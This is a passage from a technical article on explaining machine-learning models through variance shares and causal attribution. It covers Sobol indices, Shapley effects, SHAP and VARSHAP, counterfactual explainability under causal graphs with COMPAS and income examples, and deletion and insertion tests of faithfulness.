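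With 10,000 random pairs, the estimate of 250 would typically be off by about 3, so the upper index would be 0.714, give or take 0.01. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of model runs needed to estimate both indices for all d features as N × (d + 2), where N is the number of draws. For 20 features and 10,000 draws, that is 220,000 runs. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of features, whereas the number of coalitions in the exact Shapley formula doubles with each added feature.

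If a model does not use a feature, every difference is exactly 0 and so is the estimate. But an estimate of 0 does not prove that the model ignores the feature, because, as in the auditor's test of salary rises, a run of zeros cannot rule out a rare exception. A small upper index supports a weaker guarantee. If the true index is 0.01, the formula implies that redrawing the feature moves the output by a standard deviation or more at most 2% of the time.

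Owen reports upper indices for the height by which water overtops a dyke, using 100,000 runs of a flood model with eight inputs. The river's maximum annual flow has an index of 0.35, the height of the dyke has 0.28, and the length of the river stretch has less than one millionth. An engineer could fix the length at its average and lose almost none of the variance, if the assumed range of lengths is right.

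Upper indices add up to more than 1 whenever features interact, because an interaction is counted once for each feature in it. The sum, which Owen calls the mean dimension, therefore measures how much a model depends on interactions. It is 1.071 for the loan score and 2 for the staircase light. Interactions' total share of the variance can't exceed the sum minus 1, so they account for at most 7.1% of the variance in the loan score. Owen estimated a sum of about 1.005 for one mathematical test function with 500 inputs.

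Trained models may often be closer to that function than to the staircase light. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) found that terms with one or two features often captured most of the output's variance in the datasets and models they tested. Where that holds, SHAP's averaging over a huge number of interactions is much less of a concern, at least for typical predictions.

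### Shapley effects and SHAP scores

When features interact, neither index divides the variance exactly. In the loan example, the lower indices add up to 0.929 and the upper ones to 1.071. Shapley effects add up to 1 because they split each interaction's variance equally among the features involved. The job gets 225 + 12.5 = 237.5, or 0.679 of the variance, and the home gets 112.5, or 0.321. Shapley effects are the Shapley values of a game in which each coalition's value is the variance its features explain together, without the other features.

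When features are independent, a feature's Shapley effect lies between its lower and upper Sobol indices. Owen thinks the Shapley effect is the more reasonable way to allocate importance, but notes that the Sobol indices are easier to compute and bound it.

Shapley effects are easy to confuse with SHAP scores. Herren and colleagues show that, for independent features, SHAP divides the same ANOVA terms equally, but it does so at a single input and without squaring them. The result is a number of points with a sign, where a Shapley effect is a share of variance for the whole population. For the four kinds of applicant, the SHAP scores are:

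| Applicant | Prediction | SHAP score of job | SHAP score of home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and home | 60 | +17.5 | +12.5 |
| Job only | 30 | +12.5 | −12.5 |
| Home only | 20 | −17.5 | +7.5 |
| Neither | 10 | −12.5 | −7.5 |

For an applicant with a job but no home, the two features have equal and opposite effects on the output. Across all applicants, though, having a job accounts for about twice as much of the output's variance as having a home.

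The global figures can be calculated from the local ones. Multiplying the job's score in each row by the prediction's distance from 30 and averaging over the four rows gives (525 + 0 + 175 + 250)/4 = 237.5, which is the job's Shapley effect before dividing by the total variance. But the Shapley effects aren't enough to recover any row of the table. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) gives the example of a model that sets health insurance premiums, where the features that matter most for one policyholder can differ from those that matter most for the whole portfolio. A customer who asks why her premium is high needs an answer about her own case, while a regulator may care more about the portfolio.

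### Is the upper index the right measure?

Gao and Zhao prove that, for independent features, the upper index is the only measure that satisfies five axioms, up to a choice of scale. The axioms concern how much a group of features explains of an outcome:

- Symmetry: the order in which we list the features makes no difference.
- Totality: all the features together explain as much of the outcome as the outcome explains of itself, and this amount is never negative.
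- Continuity: that total changes only slightly if the outcome's distribution changes slightly.
- Additivity: if the outcome is the sum of two independent features, the total is the sum of what they explain of each part.
- Linearity: to find how much the other features explain when we set one feature aside, fix that feature at each of its possible values, find how much the others explain in each case, and take the average.

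By a 1999 theorem of Mattner, additivity, continuity and nonnegativity together imply that the total is a constant multiple of the variance. Linearity then determines each group's amount. The job's amount is the average variance when the home is held fixed. That variance is 400 for homeowners and 100 for everyone else, so the average is 250, which is again the upper index.

Gao and Zhao call linearity the key axiom, and the loan example supports this. Linearity requires the job to get 250, but the lower index gives it 225 and the Shapley effect gives it 237.5. Both measures satisfy the other four axioms, if a group's Shapley effect is the sum of its members' effects. So the theorem favours the upper index only for people who accept linearity, and whether they should depends on their question. Linearity suits someone who wants to know how uncertain the output would remain if every feature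 but one were known. It is hard to see why someone who wants to divide credit should accept it, since the resulting shares add up to more than 1.

### Variance near a single input

Sobol indices can also explain individual predictions. Fel and colleagues fade each region of a single image by a random amount and compute the indices for the model's output. The program draws these amounts independently, so the standard theory applies even though neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly related. If a region's upper index is much larger than its lower index, its effect depends on what else is visible. With a grid of 11 by 11 regions and 32 draws, one explanation takes 3,936 model runs.

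*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) uses the Shapley formula to divide the output's variance among the features of a single input. The method adds random noise to the features and measures the variance of the output, then fixes the features at their actual values one by one. A feature's score is the average drop in variance when it is fixed, taken over all possible orders. For a linear model, the score is the feature's squared coefficient times the variance of its noise.

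The VARSHAP paper objects that SHAP's scores for one person depend on how the model treats people who are nothing like that person. It simulated three groups of patients, A, B and C, and explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A. In one version, every patient's outcome was X₁ + 0.2X₂. In the other, group C's outcome was X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂, while A and B stayed the same. The model behaved the same way near the chosen patient in both versions, but SHAP's score for X₂ went from positive to negative. VARSHAP's and LIME's scores stayed much more consistent.

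SHAP compares a patient with the average, and the change to group C altered that average. Gajewski and colleagues call this dependence an inherent flaw in SHAP, but it suits a patient who asks "why is my risk higher than other people's?", because that question is also about the other people. VARSHAP instead suits the question of which features the prediction is sensitive to near this patient.

VARSHAP is not fully local either. It adds noise to each feature in proportion to that feature's variance in the training data. If group C's values of X₂ became more spread out, the noise would grow and the scores in group A would change, even if the model stayed the same. Fixing a feature can also increase the variance. In the loan example, learning that an applicant owns a home raises it from 350 to 400. Sobol indices avoid this by averaging over homeowners and everyone else.

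The benchmark results favour VARSHAP overall, but not on faithfulness, which matters most here. On three datasets with three models each, its best versions had an average rank of 3.39 among eight method settings, against 3.74 for Kernel SHAP with sampled data (lower is better). VARSHAP ranked first on five of the six tests of robustness and simplicity, but on none of the six faithfulness tests, of which Kernel SHAP and LIME led three each. Its overall lead therefore comes from steadier, more concise explanations, and these results give no sign that its explanations match the model better.

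### What the shares leave out

A variance share depends on the assumed distribution of inputs as well as on the model. If 90% of the lender's applicants had a steady job, instead of half, the job's upper index would fall from 0.714 to 0.315 and the home's would rise from 0.357 to 0.717, even with the same formula. The job would account for less variance because most applicants would no longer differ in it. Likewise, river length had almost no influence in the flood model partly because the analysts let it vary only between 4,990 and 5,010 metres.

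When the inputs' true distribution is uncertain, an analyst can measure how sensitive the Sobol' indices are to changes in it. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) presents a method for doing this with the joint distribution, and *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) adapts the method to independent inputs whose individual distributions are uncertain.

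The shares also have no sign, so they can't show whether a feature helps or harms applicants. Suppose the lender swapped the scores of applicants with and without a steady job, both among homeowners and among everyone else. A job would then lower the score instead of raising it, but its index would still be 0.714. VARSHAP has the same limitation because it is also built on squared deviations.

An input that rarely affects the output can account for very little of its variance, even when the effect is large. Suppose the lender adds a fraud flag that takes 100 points off the score of one applicant in 10,000. This turns every flagged applicant's score negative, but the flag accounts for only about 0.3% of the variance. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, warn that ordinary sensitivity analysis may be uninformative about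 failures for this kind of reason. As a remedy, they describe replacing the output with a yes/no variable for failure. If "failure" means a negative score, the flag's index becomes 1 and the other two inputs' indices become 0.

That remedy requires knowing which failure to look for, and it takes a lot of computation. Under Monteiro and colleagues' rule of thumb, simple random sampling would need about a million runs to estimate a one-in-10,000 failure rate to within 10%. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) recommends using global measures to find the dominant variables, then local attributions to examine particular regions such as critical failure modes.

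The most serious problem arises when features depend on each other. In the earlier model f = a, where b always copies a, knowing either feature determines the output, so each has a lower index of 1 and the two "shares" add up to 2. Once we know one feature, there is no variance left for the other to explain, so each upper index is 0. The lower index is then larger than the upper one, and neither can be read as a share of the variance. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* shows in experiments that even the two indices together can fail to measure sensitivity properly when inputs are dependent.

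Shapley effects still add up to 1 in this case and are never negative, but they become harder to interpret. Here a and b get 0.5 each, although the model does not use b. The two switches of the staircase light also get 0.5 each, and the light does depend on both. Monteiro and colleagues note that Shapley effects can be positive for an input that has no effect, and that they cannot separate interaction from dependence.

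Another approach generalises the ANOVA itself. Ferrere and colleagues study a version in which each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own features, but may be correlated with other terms. They show how to construct the terms explicitly for continuous features, provided that the probability density stays above some positive minimum throughout a box of feature values, which rules out features that are exact copies of each other.

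Even when the terms are unique, their variances need not add up to the output's variance, because correlated terms can partly cancel. Gao and Zhao discuss an index that assigns each term its covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance. These shares add up to 1, but some can be negative. For example, if f = x₁ − 0.5x₂, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, then x₁ gets 133% of the variance and x₂ gets −33%.

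The shares can also depend on which features the analyst lists. Gao and Zhao give an example with three variables, each +1 or −1, in which the second always equals the product of the first and third. One model outputs the second variable and another multiplies the first by the third, so the two models agree in every case that can occur. Each model's own inputs are independent. If both analyses include the first variable, its upper index is 0 for the model that outputs the second variable and 1 for the model that multiplies. Gao and Zhao's counterfactual explainability is meant to resolve such conflicts by requiring the analyst to state which variables cause which.

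## What changes when inputs must obey a causal graph?

The pick-freeze method measures how much a feature matters by redrawing it while holding the other features fixed. The refused applicant has a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000. If the new salary is 200,000, the method scores someone who earns 200,000 and has 25,000 in the bank. The earlier savings equation was balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U is everything else that affects savings. This person's U would have to be −35,000, so no such person exists if nobody's U is that low.

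A redraw that follows the causal graph instead keeps the applicant's own U of 2,500, changes the salary to 200,000, and recalculates the balance as 62,500. The savings equation can produce this combination of salary and balance.

An input is causally admissible if the assumed causal model can generate it, with or without a permitted intervention. The term is not standard, and authors differ on which interventions they permit. For example, a gift from a relative raises someone's balance but not their salary, so permitting gifts makes more combinations of salary and balance admissible. If an analyst may set any feature to any value, the graph rules out no combinations. Janzing and colleagues in effect take this position when they defend the marginal version of SHAP, because anyone can type any two numbers into the lender's program.

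### Redrawing the noise

Gao and Zhao took the idea for counterfactual explainability from twin studies, which estimate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait such as height that is due to genes. They define heritability using hypothetical twins who grow up in exactly the same environment but get their genes in two independent draws. The twins' heights would be uncorrelated if only genes mattered and equal if only environment mattered. Heritability is 1 minus the correlation between their heights, so a correlation of 0.3 means a heritability of 0.7. Dividing the variance of the difference in the twins' heights by twice the variance of height gives the same number.

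No real twins are like this, since even non-identical twins share many of their genes. The new definition generalises Falconer's formula, which geneticists have long used to compare the correlations in identical and non-identical twins.

The definition assumes that genes and environment do not affect each other. But salary affects balance, so redrawing the two separately would bring back the impossible applicants. Gao and Zhao instead redraw each variable's intrinsic noise, the part that its causes in the graph do not determine. For balance, this is U. Salary has no causes in the graph, so its intrinsic noise is the salary itself. The causal model assumes that these noises are independent, even though salary and balance are not.

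The counterfactual explainability of a set of variables S is

Var(Y − Y′) / (2 × Var(Y)),

where Y is the outcome and Y′ is the outcome after redrawing the noise of the variables in S. A program can estimate it in three steps:

1. Draw noise for every variable and compute the variables in causal order, ending with Y.
2. Redraw the noise of the variables in S, keep all the other noise, and compute everything again to get Y′.
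3. Repeat many times, then divide the variance of Y − Y′ by twice the variance of Y.

When the features are independent and fully determine the outcome, the result is the upper Sobol index.

Suppose that salaries have a standard deviation of 20,000 and U has one of 5,000. Substituting the savings equation into the lender's formula gives

score = 2.5 × salary + 5 × U − 225,000.

Salary contributes a variance of 50,000² and U contributes 25,000², so salary's counterfactual explainability is 0.8 and the balance's is 0.2. An analyst who ignored the graph and drew salary and balance independently would get 0.21 for salary and 0.79 for the balance, almost the reverse. Salary gets more credit under the graph because people with higher salaries also save more.

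The 0.8 therefore depends on both the lender's formula and the applicants' saving habits. If people stopped saving from their salaries, and U varied as before, salary's share would fall to 0.39 without any change to the program. Programs A and B from earlier, which compute the same function by different steps, get the same shares, 0.8 and 0.2.

The measure gives definite scores even when one variable copies another. Gao and Zhao describe a video that someone reposts without permission. The copy has no noise of its own, so the original scores 1 and the copy scores 0, even if the outcome depends directly only on the copy. Shapley effects would give each 0.5. Scoring the copy 0 makes sense for rewarding the creator, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know which input a program reads.

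### Three graphs for the same data

The earlier example of a staircase light with two switches shows how much the graph matters. Let W₁ and W₂ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = W₁ × W₂. Gao and Zhao compare three causal models of these variables. In the models, E₁ and E₂ are independent noise terms, each also +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Arrow between the switches | Equations | Score of W₁ | Score of W₂ |
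|---|---|---|---|
| None | W₁ = E₁, W₂ = E₂ | 1 | 1 |
| W₁ → W₂ | W₁ = E₁, W₂ = W₁ × E₂ | 0 | 1 |
| W₂ → W₁ | W₂ = E₂, W₁ = W₂ × E₁ | 1 | 0 |

With no arrow, the switches are independent, so the scores are their upper Sobol indices, which are both 1.

With an arrow from W₁ to W₂, flipping the first switch also flips the second, so the light doesn't change. Because W₁ squared is always 1, Y = W₁ × W₁ × E₂ = E₂. All the variation in Y therefore comes from redrawing E₂, and redrawing E₁ has no effect. In the third case, the arrow runs from W₂ to W₁ and the roles of E₁ and E₂ are swapped.

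All three models produce the same data. The four combinations of switches are equally common, and the light always follows their product. Someone who only watches the switches cannot tell which model is true, but an experimenter could flip one by hand and see whether the other moves.

The example depends on an exact cancellation, and researchers often assume that such cancellations don't occur. If E₂ were +1 in 60% of cases in the second model, the two switches would be correlated, and an observer would know that something connected them. But the correlation alone would not show which switch controls the other.

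### Adding variables to the graph

The graph also resolves the earlier conflict between two models that always give the same output. One model outputs the second of three variables, and the other multiplies the first and third. Suppose the first and third variables cause the second. If an analyst lists only the first and second, the third becomes the second's intrinsic noise. Redrawing the first variable then still changes the output, and its score is 1 for both models.

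Gao and Zhao prove a more general result, which they call ancestral consistency. A set of variables is ancestral if it includes all its causes in the graph. The joint score of such a set stays the same when the analyst adds intermediate steps between existing variables, as long as the additions do not introduce a common cause of existing variables. If the analyst adds new causes of the set, the score stays the same once the set is expanded to include them.

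A test of this approach used 1994 income data for 36,566 US-born adults aged 25 or over. Nothing in the causal graph causes sex, so the score for sex should not depend on whether the graph includes race and education. The estimates were broadly consistent across three graphs. Shapley values lack this property because adding education to the analysis removes half of the interaction between sex and education from the score for sex.

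Ancestral consistency does not protect education's score, because sex and race influence education in the graph. If an analyst added exam results as another cause of education, some of education's intrinsic noise would become the noise of exam results, which could lower education's score.

### What the data cannot settle

Even a correct graph and unlimited data may not determine the score. Suppose a randomly chosen half of a group takes a course. Those who don't take it are equally likely to get 0 or 2 points on a test, and those who take it are equally likely to get 2 or 4. These results fit a course that adds 2 points for everyone, but they also fit one that adds 4 points for people who would have got 0 and nothing for people who would have got 2.

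Both stories fit the data, but the course's counterfactual explainability is 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. Nobody can both take the course and skip it, so even a perfect experiment can't show which story is true. This example is from Gao and Zhao, with the numbers shifted and a story added.

Full access to a model does not solve this problem. Suppose the outcome is the output of a model that repeats the test score. We know everything about this model, but the course's score could still be 0.5 or 1 because we are uncertain how the course affects people.

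Gao and Zhao get a single number by assuming comonotonicity, under which the graph and the data determine the score. Comonotonicity means that people keep their rank, so if one person would score higher than another without the course, they would score at least as high as the other with it. This holds if the course adds 2 points for everyone, but not if it lifts the 0-scorers to 4 while the 2-scorers stay at 2. It also holds for the savings equation, where a higher salary adds the same amount to everyone's balance.

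Without assuming comonotonicity, the range of possible scores can be very wide. For people aged 45 to 50 in the 1994 income data, sex's estimated score is 0.093 under comonotonicity but could be as high as 0.977 otherwise. For race, the range runs from 0.003 to 0.858. The true upper limits may be somewhat lower, because Gao and Zhao did not use the tightest possible upper bound. In both cases, the comonotone score is a valid lower bound. So, if the graph is right and the estimates are accurate, the data support the claim that sex explains at least 9% of the variation in log income in this age group, but they don't establish 9% as the actual figure.

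The scores also depend on the statistical method. The main estimates used flexible models of the whole distribution of education and income. A simpler method, which assumed that the noise had the same distribution for everyone, gave scores for education as low as a fifth of the main estimates. Another, which assumed bell-shaped noise, gave scores for sex up to three times the main estimates.

### Estimating and testing the score

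Some of these difficulties shrink when researchers assign the features at random, because they then know that the features don't influence one another. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (Zhang and Gao, 2026) develops confidence intervals and a test for this setting. The methods need only a dataset, not a model that the analyst can run on any input. Zhang and Gao still assume that each person's noise is the same whatever the features are, a stronger version of comonotonicity.

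Zhang and Gao's estimator fits a model to part of the data and uses the rest to correct the resulting bias. One version also exploits the independence of the features, which in theory makes it at least as precise as the simpler version. But it has to estimate more intermediate quantities, and they recommend the simpler version when those estimates may be poor.

A score of exactly zero needs separate treatment because the usual confidence intervals fail there. A zero score also implies much more than a zero average effect. A feature that helps half the population and harms the other half equally has a zero average effect but a positive score. Zhang and Gao show that, for independent features, a score of zero means that changing the feature would make no difference to anyone, except perhaps in cases with probability zero.

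This allows a simple test. If the feature makes no difference to anyone, the analyst can shuffle its values among the participants and keep their outcomes as they are. The test compares the score estimated from the real data with the scores from many random shuffles. If the real score is unusually high, the analyst rejects the hypothesis that the feature makes no difference to anyone.

Zhang and Gao applied these methods to an experiment in which 1,396 respondents chose which of two fictional immigrants to admit to the United States. An immigrant's job plans explained 8.8% of the variation in choices (95% confidence interval 7.5% to 10.2%). Education and profession explained 5.8%. Gender explained an estimated 0.1%, and the shuffling test gave no evidence that it mattered, though it may still have mattered to some respondents. All three reported confidence intervals for interactions between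 features included zero.

The original experimenters restricted some combinations of attributes. Zhang and Gao's test is exact only if its shuffles follow the same restrictions, and Zhang and Gao did not have the full rules. Their methods also don't yet cover features that influence one another, the case counterfactual explainability was meant to handle.

### Reoffending in the COMPAS data

COMPAS is a tool that US courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Xiong and Gao's *Technical Report* (October 2026) applied counterfactual explainability to the COMPAS dataset of 7,214 defendants. The outcome it explained was whether a defendant reoffended within two years, according to the data. The tool's risk score does not appear in the causal graph, so the results can't show whether COMPAS relies on race or treats anyone unfairly.

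In the graph, nothing causes race, sex or age group. All three can affect a defendant's number of prior offences, the severity of the charge, and reoffending. Prior offences and the charge can also affect reoffending.

Xiong and Gao used gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict the quantiles of each variable that has causes in the graph. For example, the 0.75 quantile of prior offences is the number that 75% of people of a given race, sex and age do not exceed. A random number between 0 and 1 serves as the noise, so a draw of 0.75 selects that quantile. The program applies comonotonicity by keeping this number when it changes a simulated defendant's age, so the defendant has the same rank among people of the new age.

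They simulated 10,000 defendants, repeated this 8 times, and averaged the results. Age scored 0.128, race 0.050 and sex 0.034. Together the three scored 0.166, less than the sum of their separate scores because of interactions. By this estimate, race, sex and age left about 83% of the variation in reoffending unexplained.

The pattern changed with age. Sex had a score of 0.103 among defendants under 25, compared with 0.019 for those aged 25 to 45 and 0.026 for those over 45. Race's score rose with age, from 0.035 in the youngest group to 0.049 and then 0.100. These scores have no sign, so Xiong and Gao fitted a separate logistic regression to find the directions. In their reference group of African-American men, for example, those under 25 reoffended more often than those aged 25 to 45.

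They also repeated the main analysis with variables missing from the graph, and with linear models instead of gradient boosting:

| Analysis | Age | Race | Sex | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 0.128 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.166 |
| Without charge severity | 0.132 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.170 |
| Without prior offences | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.123 |
| Without either | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.123 |
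| Full graph, linear models | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.040 |

Nothing in the graph causes age, so ancestral consistency implies that age's exact score should be the same whether its influence passes through prior offences or goes straight to the outcome. Xiong and Gao interpret the fall in age's score as a sign that much of its influence passes through prior offences. If the graph is right, though, the fall must come from estimation error or from comonotonicity, which can hold in one version of the graph and fail in another.

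The linear models reduce the joint score to about a quarter of its original value. Age, race and sex rank in the same order in all five analyses, so the study supports the ranking much better than it supports any particular percentage.

### Other causal scores and what they hold fixed

Several other methods combine attribution with a causal model, and their results differ largely because they hold different things fixed. Two of them modify SHAP. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects, so a cause gets credit for the influence it has through other features. Causal Shapley values average over every order, but set the known features by intervention and let the remaining features respond according to the causal graph.

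Feature b again always copies feature a, and both are 1 in half of cases, but this time the model uses only b. For a person with a = b = 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average.

- Asymmetric Shapley values give the whole 0.5 to a. Learning a already raises the expected output to 1, and learning b afterwards adds nothing.
- Causal Shapley values give 0.25 to each feature, because setting either one to 1 is enough to raise the output to 1.
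- The marginal version of SHAP gives the whole 0.5 to b, the only feature that the model reads.

If the model reads only a instead, all three methods give the whole 0.5 to a.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) starts from a different problem. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for signs of diabetes after the patient has eaten breakfast. In the paper's simulation, both carbohydrates and diabetes raise glucose. A reading of 149 means a 99.8% chance of diabetes if the breakfast contained 60 units of carbohydrate, but only about a 3% chance if it contained 120, because the food then explains most of the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader could conclude that it protects against the disease.

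For cc-Shapley values, the analyst observes the feature being scored but sets the other features by intervention. When the patient's glucose is set this way, it no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes. Breakfast then doesn't help predict diabetes, with or without the glucose value, and gets a score of zero. The zero correctly reflects that breakfast is not associated with diabetes in the world. But an accurate diagnostic model would use breakfast to correct the glucose reading, and an auditor who saw only the zero might think that the model didn't use breakfast.

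*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* by Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) is about the causes of individual outcomes. In their main example, the Old Boys' Club Bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice, a woman with bad credit, is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her for being a woman. Neither change on its own would have altered the decision, but the bank never looked at her credit, so it seems clear that it rejected her because of her gender.

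The theory of actual causality handles such cases by holding some facts fixed. Alice did not fail a credit check, and if we keep that fact fixed and imagine her as a man, she gets the loan. Changing her credit does not get her the loan, whichever facts we keep fixed.

Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI) turns this reasoning into a score. A program repeatedly draws random noise, a set of suspected causes, and a set of facts to hold fixed. It runs the causal model with the suspected causes at their actual values, then again with alternative values and the same noise. For a yes/no outcome, a feature's score is how often that feature is among the suspected causes and the actual outcome occurs in the first run but not the second.

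Urbaniak and colleagues tested this on a version of the bank that checks 20% of women and 90% of men and sometimes makes exceptions. Alice's gender scored 0.263 and her credit 0.199. When the program held no facts fixed, her credit scored higher, at 0.240 compared with 0.210 for gender.

The ranking therefore depends on both the graph and which facts the analyst lets the program hold fixed. It also relies on cases that Gao and Zhao would never generate. Under the bank's original rules, a man with bad credit always fails the check, so a case in which he hasn't failed it requires an intervention that overrides the result, which PCI permits.

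The Causal Attribution Score (CAS) limits interventions to a list of actions that someone could take, each with a baseline level and a target level. In *CAS*, Georgiades and Varnava (2026) use the Shapley formula to divide the joint effect of these actions on the real outcome, for people with the same measured characteristics. Each action's score is its share of the total contribution, ignoring signs. Suppose training would raise a jobseeker's expected income by 1,000 and moving house would lower it by 1,000, with no interaction. Each action scores 50%, though doing both would leave expected income unchanged. Georgiades and Varnava therefore say that anyone choosing an action also needs the original signed effects.

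In simulations with three actions and known effects, CAS had an average error of 0.107, compared with 0.173 for a method that evaluated each action separately. The advantage grew with stronger interactions and disappeared without them. The formula predicts this, because an action's Shapley value is its own effect when actions don't interact.

| Score | What changes | What stays fixed | What it explains |
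|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explainability | The intrinsic noise of chosen variables | The noise of all other variables | The variance of a real or predicted outcome |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Which features we know, with causes before effects | The observed values of features already known | One prediction |
| Causal Shapley values | Which features we set, in any order | The values of features already set | One prediction |
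| cc-Shapley | Whether we observe the scored feature | The other features in the coalition, set by intervention | The expected real outcome |
| PCI | Suspected causes, to alternative values | The noise and selected facts about the case | One outcome of a causal model |
| CAS | Listed actions, from baseline to target | Measured characteristics and the levels of the other actions | The expected real outcome |

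### Who knows the graph?

All of these methods need causal knowledge that analysts rarely have. This is a serious objection, since the two switches' scores range from 0 to 1 with identical data. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that PCI assumes a causal model and does not determine whether the available evidence can identify it.

Gao and Zhao reply that the graph makes an explanation's assumptions clear, and that people with different causal beliefs may reasonably explain the same outcome differently. An analyst who leaves out the graph still makes causal assumptions when drawing conclusions about the world. Treating salary and balance as independent amounts to drawing a graph with no arrow between them, and that assumption is why the balance got 79% of the variance.

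Making assumptions explicit in a graph is better than ignoring the dependence between features, but an explicit assumption can still be false. The COMPAS graph treats race and age as unrelated. Yet everyone in the data is a defendant, and if race and age both affect who becomes a defendant, they may be related in the data even if they are unrelated in the wider population. Some assumptions also don't appear in the graph. For example, no arrow represents comonotonicity, though the scores in the income data depend heavily on it.

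The objection is weaker when researchers randomise the features, as in the immigration experiment, or when the variables are units inside a neural network, whose connections define the graph. In other cases, an analyst can calculate the score under every graph that informed people consider plausible and report only the conclusions that hold in all of them. Xiong and Gao found the same ranking of age, race and sex in the COMPAS data under all four graphs they tried, but in every graph they assumed that race, sex and age have no common causes.

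## How do researchers test whether an explanation is faithful?

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features identically. Researchers rarely know the correct explanation, so they usually test explanations indirectly, by changing the input or the model and checking whether the results fit the explanation.

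Researchers have many such tests. Dembinsky and colleagues drew their 41 groups of metrics from 362 publications, counting only metrics that need no human judges. They sort the groups by seven desirable qualities, including faithfulness (which they call fidelity), brevity, consistency and plausibility to people.

### Deleting and inserting features

The deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, so a lower average output is better. The insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly and a higher average is better.

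Suppose the lender adopts a new rule. Applicants get 40 points if they have a steady job or a guarantor, with nothing extra for having both, and 30 points if they own a home. An applicant with all three scores 70. Here are two explanations of that score:

- Explanation X: home 30, job 20, guarantor 20.
- Explanation Y: job 40, home 30, guarantor 0.

X is the result of SHAP with a reference applicant who has none of the three. Y gives the job all of the 40 points that either the job or the guarantor could have earned. Both explanations add up to 70, so checking the total can't separate them. The two tests give these scores:

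| Test and order | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, X (home, job, guarantor) | 70 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Deletion, Y (job, home, guarantor) | 70 | 70 | 40 | 0 | 45 |
| Insertion, X (home, job, guarantor) | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 42.5 |
| Insertion, Y (job, home, guarantor) | 0 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 45 |

X does better on deletion and Y does better on insertion. Deleting the job doesn't lower the score at first, because the guarantor still earns the 40 points, while deleting the home lowers it by 30 immediately. But for an applicant who starts with nothing, a job adds more than a home does. Both results are valid, because deletion shows what the score depends on when everything else is in place, while insertion shows which features are enough to produce a high score.

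With images, the steps are much larger. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 steps and fills the deleted pixels with the dataset's average colour. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the text at a time and measures how often the model's answer changes.

Papers also define deletion differently. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives a formula that removes the lowest-ranked features first. With the same replacement values, this tests the same inputs as insertion in reverse order, so the two scores can never disagree as the deletion and insertion scores do for the lender.

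### What replaces a deleted feature?

As with SHAP, the tester has to choose what replaces a missing feature. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by their deletion scores on over 2,000 photographs, using one image classifier. The ranking changed greatly depending on whether the replacement was a single colour, random noise, shuffled pixels or something else.

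The same problem arises with a linear model. Suppose the lender's original formula, salary + 5 × balance − 225,000, is applied to someone with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 10,000. Setting the salary to zero lowers the score by 75,000, and setting the balance to zero lowers it by 50,000. But if the tester instead adds the same random amount to either feature, the score changes five times as much for the balance. An explanation that ranks salary first therefore does better when tested with zeros, and one that ranks the balance first does better when tested with noise. Picard and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, zeros favour methods that multiply a feature's weight by its value, while uniform noise favours methods that report the weight alone.

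Edited inputs can also be unlike anything in the training data. A classifier that has only seen whole photographs may behave erratically when half the pixels are grey, so a drop in its output could mean either that the deleted pixels mattered or that the image had become strange. Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings were much steadier than deletion rankings across 11 kinds of replacement, but 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the images were very unlike normal ones. An explanation can therefore do well on insertion by quickly making a strange image look normal to the model.

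Picard and colleagues wanted a replacement that removes information and keeps the image normal, but none of the existing ones they tested did both. With most of them, the classifier still confidently named a class even when the whole image was replaced. They proposed generating a replacement for each model by searching for an image that produces no activity in the layer just before the output. This improved the trade-off between the two goals but did not remove it.

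### Comparing scores with output changes

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Two other tests also use the sizes of the scores. Faithfulness correlation removes many random sets of features and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the removed features' scores. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* does this with 100 random sets, each containing about 5% of an image's values. Infidelity measures the average squared error instead. For yes/no features that the tester sets to zero, it is

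infidelity = E[(sum of the removed features' scores − drop in output)²].

A high correlation shows that larger scores go with larger drops, but it doesn't show that the scores have the right size. Multiplying them all by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, an error that infidelity would detect.

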